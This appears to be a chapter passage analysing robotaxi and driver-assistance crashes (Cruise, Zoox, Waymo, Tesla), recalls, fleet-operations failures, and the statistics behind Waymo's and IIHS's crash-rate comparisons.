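Sometimes neither the driver nor the system brakes or steers before a crash. The NTSB describes one such crash on I-95, in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra at 72 mph. The crash killed the Elantra's driver and the driver of a Prius in front of it. Moments before the impact, a car ahead of the Ford had swerved around the Elantra, so the Ford's driver may have had little time to see it.

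### Stopped in a live lane

The driver of the Elantra died in a stopped car. The NTSB reports that in another case, on I-10, a Ford hit a Honda stopped in the center lane, killing the Honda's driver. The weather was clear and the road was lit.

Two Tesla drivers died in a similar way in October 2025, and their cars' use of driver assistance became widely known only in August 2026. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* describes the earlier crash. At about 9:25 p.m. on October 6, a 2020 Model 3 was stopped in the center eastbound lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. A semi truck tried to avoid it but clipped its rear and pushed it into another semi. The Florida Highway Patrol did not know why the car had stopped.

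The other crash happened just after 3 a.m. on October 31 on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a Ford F-350 pickup hit the back of another 2020 Model 3 in clear weather. Electrek linked both crashes to Tesla's reports to NHTSA by matching details such as the place, car model and time.

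Both crash reports list the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as 0 mph. Tesla redacted the description of each crash, the software version and whether the car was within its approved operating area (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*). The public therefore doesn't know why either car stopped or whether it was using Autopilot or FSD.

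The car may have braked falsely, or the driver may have had a medical emergency and the system held the car in place. In the second case, the system might have worked as its designers intended and still left the car in a dangerous place on the road. NHTSA's reporting rule covers any system in use within 30 seconds of a crash, so the public reports don't establish what the system was doing when the trucks arrived.

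### The Cruise crash

The Tesla crashes show that stopping in a lane is dangerous, but pulling over can be worse, as a crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, showed. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, along with Exponent's partly redacted technical analysis.

At about 9:29 p.m., a pedestrian was crossing at 5th and Market Streets against the signal. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car began braking a quarter of a second before it hit her.

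| Seconds after the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side collision |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | Differences between wheel speeds trigger a degraded mode |
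| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software either kept the car in place or pulled it out of traffic after a collision, depending on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car should have stayed in place after a frontal collision with a pedestrian. However, the software had lost track of the woman's true position, so it classified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over.

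The car was already in the outermost lane, which should have satisfied the instruction to pull over. But the lane's edge was mislabeled in the car's map, so the software didn't classify the position as a stopping place. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her body was holding back one of the wheels, and the car stopped only because its wheel sensors detected this. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

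Exponent found no hardware or software failure, meaning that everything worked as built. The car's body blocked much of the lidar's view of the woman at impact. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car had sensor data showing that it should not move, but it based its decision on a wrong reconstruction of the collision.

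Koopman argues that the car should have waited for remote staff before moving. They connected within about five seconds, and one later described seeing the pedestrian on the hood and hearing the bumps. Waiting ten seconds would therefore probably have prevented the dragging, with little disruption on a city street where traffic had already stopped. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have favored pulling over quickly because critics had attacked it for cars that blocked traffic.

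The car might also have avoided the initial impact. Exponent calculated that the car could have stopped in time if it had requested braking when the woman landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. A typical human driver could not have reacted that fast.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed it so that a car in the same situation would stay where it was. It estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The crash came after just over five million miles. The chance of at least one such crash by then would be about 39 percent at a rate of one per 10 million miles and 5 percent at one per 100 million, so the higher rate fits the record better.

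### The Zoox smoke recall

A car can also fail to begin these responses because it doesn't recognize that its view is blocked. On June 20, 2026, an empty robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, came upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car drove into the scene, which nobody had yet closed off with cones, then braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped.

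A Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke in Las Vegas, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*. A remote worker guided the car as it reversed out. Firefighters or other responders then put cones across two of the three through lanes. Zoox identified no injuries.

Zoox recalled the software in 105 vehicles because in some situations it "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". As a temporary measure, the company strengthened its procedures for keeping cars away from active fires. On July 15, it released new software to all affected vehicles in use on public roads. After reviewing its records, Zoox concluded that only one such event had occurred.

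The filing leaves the cause blank and doesn't include how the new software detects smoke, so outsiders can't judge how well the remedy works. Smoke is difficult to handle because a car that treated every cloud of exhaust as a solid object would keep braking unnecessarily. But if the software removes smoke from the lidar data and treats the road behind it as empty, the car may drive into a space it can't see. It is better to treat smoke as something that hides the road, and slow down until the car can stop within the distance it can still see.

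The week before Zoox's recall, the top US auto safety official warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

### When hundreds of cars ask for help

Remote staff can help one car in smoke, but they can't help a whole fleet at once. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. The cars' sensors were working, but the outage led many cars to need that confirmation for the same reason.

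Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours, they had no notable problems at dark intersections. At about 5 p.m., the vehicles' requests rose well above normal and answers slowed, leaving some cars stopped at intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

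A modest rise in requests for remote help can cause a long wait. Suppose 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If the cars send 30 a minute, most get an answer quickly. If they send 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait five minutes.

The waiting cars then block others. Some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, according to a comment published by Stanford CIS, a law and technology center. Staff who help each car separately may not realize that one has to move before another can.

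Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of them, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo says the total includes stops in ordinary traffic jams. It has not published how long the stops lasted, so a car that drove on by itself might have blocked an intersection for half an hour first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, so most crossings went well.

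*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

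Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service, which stops new trips but doesn't clear cars that are already stuck. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so cars there need less confirmation. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologized and agreed that companies rely too much on first responders to move disabled cars, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

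These changes specifically address power cuts. Sudden fog or a faulty software update could also make hundreds of cars ask for help at once, and information about power cuts wouldn't help them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. A car that loses its connection can't ask for help, so it needs a safe way to get out of traffic by itself.

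### Restricting service in bad weather

An operator can avoid many of these situations by keeping cars out of conditions they can't handle. The operational design domain sets the outer limits, and a control center can tighten them from hour to hour. The center might keep the fleet off freeways, lower the maximum speed, stop accepting trips in one district or suspend service in the whole city.

Partial restrictions are often sufficient. In the earlier lidar example, the safe speed in fog with 50 meters of visibility was 25 mph. A car limited by that sensor could still use city streets but not a freeway. In heavy rain, the operator might also have to keep its cars off streets that tend to flood, because standing water can hide the road surface from every sensor.

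The operator has to suspend service before bad weather arrives. If passengers need up to 25 minutes to finish their trips and the cars need another 15 minutes to reach a depot, the operator has to stop accepting trips 40 minutes before fog makes the roads unsafe. If only half of its fog warnings are right, half of its suspensions will be unnecessary. But if it waits until it is certain, hundreds of its cars will have to look for somewhere to stop in the fog.

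In response to the power cut, Waymo withdrew its cars by telling them to pull over and park, then bringing them back to its depots in waves so that they wouldn't add to the congestion. After the smoke incident, Zoox imposed a similar but local restriction, keeping its cars away from fires while engineers changed the software.

Forecasts and weather stations can't replace checks on the car itself, as Smith and colleagues concluded from their outdoor tests. Fog can also be much thicker in a valley than at the nearest station. A fleet can partly make up for this by sharing its cars' measurements. If several cars on the same road report that their lidar range has halved, the control center can send other cars around the fog. The first car to reach the fog gets no warning and has to slow down by itself.

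## The crash record and what it says about sensing

Waymo is the only US robotaxi company that publishes how many miles its cars drive without a driver, so it is the only one whose crash rate outsiders can calculate. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number it would expect if human drivers had driven the same distance in the same places. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

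| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |

The counts include crashes that other drivers caused. They also measure the whole system, including how fast and cautiously it drives, so judging the sensing from them requires further analysis.

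### How Waymo estimates the human crash rate

Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and total miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets, because it has too few freeway miles for a comparison.

Waymo then adjusts the human crash rate for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do half their driving in each. Their average is four. If Waymo does three-quarters of its driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs, its cars should be compared with a human rate of five.

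The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, both cars count, just as a Waymo counts when it collides with someone. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, so counting crashes would understate the human rate by almost half.

Waymo's largest correction is for injury crashes that police never hear about, which NHTSA estimates are 32 percent of the total. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, human drivers would be expected to have about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, and this omission probably favors the human drivers.

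The human mileage data are also annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the higher crash rates late at night. The human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or texting, so beating the average is easier than beating a sober, attentive driver. Many of them also drive older cars, but that explains little of the difference in injury claims. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

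The miles that robotaxis drive empty, with nobody inside to get hurt, can't explain most of the reduction either. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82 percent.

### Three crashes against 58

Waymo had only three serious crashes, and it could have had more or fewer by luck. If crashes happen independently at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. A fleet that averaged 8.8 serious crashes over this distance would have three or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time, and one that averaged 0.62 would have three or more just as rarely. The 95 percent confidence interval for Waymo's average therefore runs from 0.62 to 8.8 crashes. Dividing by 58 gives 1 to 15 percent of the human rate, a reduction of 85 to 99 percent.

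For all injury crashes, the same method gives a much narrower range of 79 to 85 percent, because chance has less effect on a count as large as 183.

These intervals account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. If the true human figure for serious crashes were 29, half of Waymo's estimate, Waymo's three crashes would still be a 90 percent reduction. The estimate would have to be more than six times too high before chance could explain the difference.

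Results for individual cities are much less certain. Two of the three serious crashes happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. Atlanta had none, a 100 percent reduction, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 serious crashes over the same 8.6 million miles, and would have none about 15 percent of the time.

### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund, made its own comparison using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's own.

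The main difficulty was deciding what counts as a crash. Companies had to tell NHTSA about minor scrapes that most people would never report to the police. The researchers removed duplicate reports, then incidents that happened on private land, with the automation switched off or without a real crash, which left 736 crashes from all companies. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one, based on the damage, the injuries and the nature of the impact. Any crash that deployed an airbag counted, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene was usually not enough.

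Only 159 of the 736 crashes met this standard, and 64 of them involved Waymo cars without a driver. Those cars drove about 50 million miles, so they had 1.28 such crashes per million miles. A 68 percent reduction implies that human drivers have about 4 per million miles. Allowing for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes, the reduction is between 59 and 75 percent.

The researchers may have misjudged individual cases, but they would have had to leave out two-thirds of the real crashes to hide a rate as high as human drivers'. Differences in reporting also bias the comparison against robotaxis. People fail to report about half of all crashes, including many that they should, while companies risk penalties if they leave any out. A robotaxi's exposed sensors also make minor impacts expensive, which can push a crash over the reporting threshold.

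The results varied widely between cities:

| City | IIHS, police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo, injury crashes, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower |

The Austin result rests on very little driving, since Waymo began limited operations there only in 2024. If Waymo had two crashes where human drivers would have had 1.92, its crash rate would be 4 percent higher than theirs, but the 95 percent interval would run from 87 percent below the human rate to almost four times that rate. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, enough to rule out an injury rate close to that of human drivers.

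The gap in San Francisco is harder to dismiss. It is probably partly because IIHS includes crashes with only property damage, and Waymo seems to be better at avoiding injuries than property damage. Waymo's benchmark also gives extra weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to have more crashes.

IIHS's study is independent of Waymo's benchmark, but the mileage data and most of the crash details come from Waymo. Both comparisons depend on Waymo reporting this data accurately.

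### What the types of crash reveal

Waymo had three serious crashes and 183 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, so sensing errors caused at most that many. The true number is almost certainly lower, because many of these crashes must have had other causes. This upper limit applies only to the conditions in which Waymo drove. None of the five areas in its crash data gets much snow, and Waymo can suspend service in bad weather.

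Crash types narrow this down a little. The table shows injury crashes for the main types.

| Type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
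| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Good sensing may explain only part of the near-disappearance of single-vehicle crashes. People often run off the road because they are drunk, asleep or driving too fast, and a computer that kept to the speed limit would avoid many of these crashes even with mediocre sensors. Likewise, a car that always stops at red lights avoids many intersection crashes, although detecting a driver who runs the light also helps.

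Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the human total. A Waymo could cause one by failing to detect a stopped car, but an inattentive driver behind a Waymo could also cause one. Each two-car crash of this type has one car in front and one behind, so about 85 of the 169 human-driven cars in the benchmark would have been hit from behind. Waymo had 88 such crashes, close to the 85 or so it would have had if its cars never hit anyone in front of them and other drivers hit them as often as they hit each other.

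Airbag deployments support this explanation. In Waymo crashes where any airbag deployed, one deployed in the Waymo only about a sixth of the time, compared with about two-thirds for human drivers. Front airbags usually deploy in the car that hits something, so in most of these crashes the other vehicle probably ran into the Waymo.

Some of these impacts from behind could still result from braking for obstacles that aren't there. But if such braking were causing many injuries, Waymo should have well over 85 front-to-rear crashes, unless drivers follow its cars at a greater distance.

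Crashes with pedestrians and cyclists are the most relevant to detection, because these people are small, often partly hidden and hard to see at night. The large reductions in these crashes would be hard to achieve with poor sensing, but a driver who approaches crosswalks slowly and never looks at a phone would also hit fewer pedestrians. The data can't show how much of the benefit comes from lidar, caution or constant attention.

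*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) applied the same crash types to an earlier 56.7 million miles. It found a 96 percent reduction in injury crashes at intersections, the same as in the newer data, and no type in which Waymo was significantly worse than human drivers. The types come from databases of human crashes and describe how the vehicles collided but not what caused the collision.

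### What a count by cause would need

To count crashes caused by poor sensing, an investigator would need to know what each sensor recorded, when the software detected the other road user, and what the car would have done with perfect information. The investigator could find out the last of these by replaying each crash in simulation with every object in its true position. If the simulated car still crashed, better sensing alone would not have prevented the crash.

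Investigators have examined only a few well-known crashes in detail. In the Uber, Cruise and Santa Monica crashes, the sensors detected the person before the impact, and most questions are about how the software responded or how fast the car was going. But these crashes are not a representative sample, because investigators chose them for being serious or controversial.

Crash rates by weather are also hard to calculate, because they require the miles that Waymo and human drivers each covered in that weather. Even with perfect records, there would be few crashes to compare. If 1 percent of Waymo's miles, or 2.7 million, were in fog, human drivers at their average crash rate would have about ten injury crashes and 0.6 serious ones over the same distance. A record of no serious crashes in fog would therefore be almost no evidence that Waymo is safer than human drivers in those conditions.

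The overall figures also combine several versions of the hardware and software. Waymo's sixth-generation system, which has fewer than half as many cameras as the fifth, began driverless operations only in February 2026. Most of the 271.3 million miles therefore come from cars with the older sensors, so the low crash rate is weak evidence that the newer ones are as good.

### Waymo's recalls

Unlike crash counts, recall filings have to describe what went wrong, so they can provide evidence about causes. Most of Waymo's major recalls in 2025 and 2026 concern how its software interpreted a scene or decided what to do.

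| Date | What the cars did | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drove past stopped school buses | The software decided the car was in the way |
| May 2026 | Slowed for flooded lanes on faster roads but did not always stop | The car responded too weakly to water it had detected |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | The software gave priority to other hazards, failed to recognize the zone, or both |
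| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Waymo is still working on a remedy |
| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for an officer directing traffic | Something briefly hid the officer |

The clearest case involves school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says a software release changed how its cars predict other road users' intentions. The new software could classify a car that had stopped for a bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on to get out of the way while the red lights were still flashing. Police issued 12 citations, but there were no collisions. Waymo says the sensors for detecting and avoiding people remained "fully functional" throughout.

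Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17, 2025, but the violations continued. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo's update, so the prediction change can't be the only cause. The NTSB is also investigating, and its findings could show whether the cars ever failed to detect a bus's lights or stop arm.

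In the flooding recall, the car slows down because it has detected a lane that might be impassable, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Sensing may still be part of the problem, since a camera or lidar can detect a wet surface without measuring the water's depth. NHTSA describes Waymo's interim remedy as tighter weather restrictions and updated maps, which keep cars away from floods but don't improve flood detection.

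The construction-zone recall comes closer to a perception failure. On April 11 and 19, 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On May 18, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. A car can detect every cone and still fail to recognize that together they close the lane. Better perception software could solve that problem, but more sensors would not.

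Waymo installed new software in June to help its cars better recognize and avoid construction zones, and slow down if they might be in one. It resumed freeway trips on June 25. Its cars entered closed lanes 11 more times between October 1 and November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). None of these incidents caused a collision or an injury.

California barred Waymo from its freeways starting November 11. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two incidents behind the decision. Three Waymos entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. Its published crash reductions cover only surface streets, so these events do not affect them.

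The recall over officers directing traffic came after a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo had followed an officer's directions but then lost sight of the officer. No sensor could have seen through the obstruction, but the software could have kept the officer's signal in memory, much as a tracker keeps track of a pedestrian who walks behind a van. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6.

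An earlier recall more likely involved a detection problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles whose software could let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers. A hanging chain is thin enough to return only a few lidar points. Zoox's smoke recall also concerned detection, since the software could fail to recognize that smoke was hiding the road.

Recalls, however, overrepresent problems in shared software relative to faults in individual sensors. If a camera fails on one car, a mechanic replaces it without a recall, but a software error affects every car with that version. Bystanders can also easily film some of the resulting behavior, such as a car passing a school bus. Recalls are still good evidence that a car with working sensors can drive dangerously.

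### Tesla and the other operators

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes but not mileage. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but without mileage these counts do not show which company's cars crashed more per mile. A company that doubled its driving would have about twice as many crashes even if its cars were just as safe.

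Raw counts also mix trivial contacts with serious crashes. In 41 percent of the collisions Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Amendments in 2025 brought the federal damage threshold closer to the one for human drivers, so crash counts from before and after them are not directly comparable.

Tesla publishes safety statistics for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but its methods make them hard to use. In a letter published in June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's claims (Senator Markey's office, 2026). The senators describe several problems, drawing on a Reuters investigation.

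Tesla counts crashes in its own cars only if an airbag deployed, but compares them with a national figure for crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Towing is more common than airbag deployment. If there were two towed vehicles for every one with an airbag deployment, a car of average safety would appear to crash half as often as average. Tesla also compares its cars with the whole US fleet, which is older on average and has fewer safety features.

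Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, whereas NHTSA's rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers toward danger and the driver takes control six seconds before the impact, Tesla doesn't count the crash. Its statistics can also omit a severe crash that destroys the equipment the car uses to report it.

Outsiders can't easily correct these problems, because Tesla regularly redacts the details of its crash reports to NHTSA. The senators say Tesla is the only company that does so. They want NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage, road types and operating conditions, along with incidents that don't end in a crash. Mileage by operating condition would be especially useful for judging sensors, because people could use it to calculate crash rates in rain or darkness. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight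 and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces broader reporting requirements.

Even perfect crash data on FSD would measure the software and its driver together. Suppose FSD makes a mistake that would cause a crash once every 50,000 miles, and drivers catch 98 percent of these mistakes. The cars would then crash once every 2.5 million miles. If a new version made half as many mistakes but drivers became complacent and caught only 96 percent, the crash rate would stay the same, and crash data alone would not show either change.

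NHTSA's investigations provide some evidence about causes, though not about rates. Besides the nine crashes in reduced visibility, NHTSA has been investigating traffic violations by cars using FSD. That investigation began in October 2025 with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries, but no deaths. Most of the incidents involved driving through red lights or into oncoming lanes.

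Some of these incidents look like perception errors, because drivers reported that the car's screen showed the wrong color for a traffic light. In others, the car stopped completely at a red light and then drove through it, which suggests that it had detected the light at first. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, perhaps because a confusing arrangement of lights and lanes misled the cars. Random sensor faults would be unlikely to recur in one place. NHTSA is also examining whether drivers had enough warning to intervene.

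### Too few miles to settle the question of deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful one. If a fleet averages r deaths per mile, the probability of no deaths in N miles is e^(−rN), which falls to 5 percent when rN is about 3. So if a fleet has driven N miles without a death, its death rate is below about 3/N with 95 percent confidence.

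US roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and the rate has since been somewhat higher. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than 1.09. Waymo's total mileage was just short of this in June 2026, and its cars drive millions of miles a week, so it must have passed 275 million soon afterward.

Passing that distance is enough only if nobody has died. Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together, so its three serious crashes could include fatal ones. Each death increases the distance needed, whoever caused the crash:

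| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate no higher than 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

A fleet that fails this test may still be safer than human drivers. A fleet with half the US death rate would have only a 22 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. The national rate is also an imperfect standard for Waymo, because it includes freeways and rural roads, while Waymo drives mostly on city streets.

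Waymo researchers also produced indirect evidence by reconstructing fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating the company's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Much of the first result is unsurprising, since the software obeys speed limits and can't be impaired by alcohol. How well the second result would hold on real roads depends partly on whether the simulation included realistic sensor errors.

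The large drop in serious crashes also makes a lower death rate likely, but deaths may not fall whenever serious crashes do. A rare sensing failure at high speed could kill several people without causing smaller crashes first. Suppose a flaw in a fleet's sensors led to one death every 200 million miles, almost half the US rate from all causes. The fleet would have about a 26 percent chance of driving 271.3 million miles without a death from the flaw.
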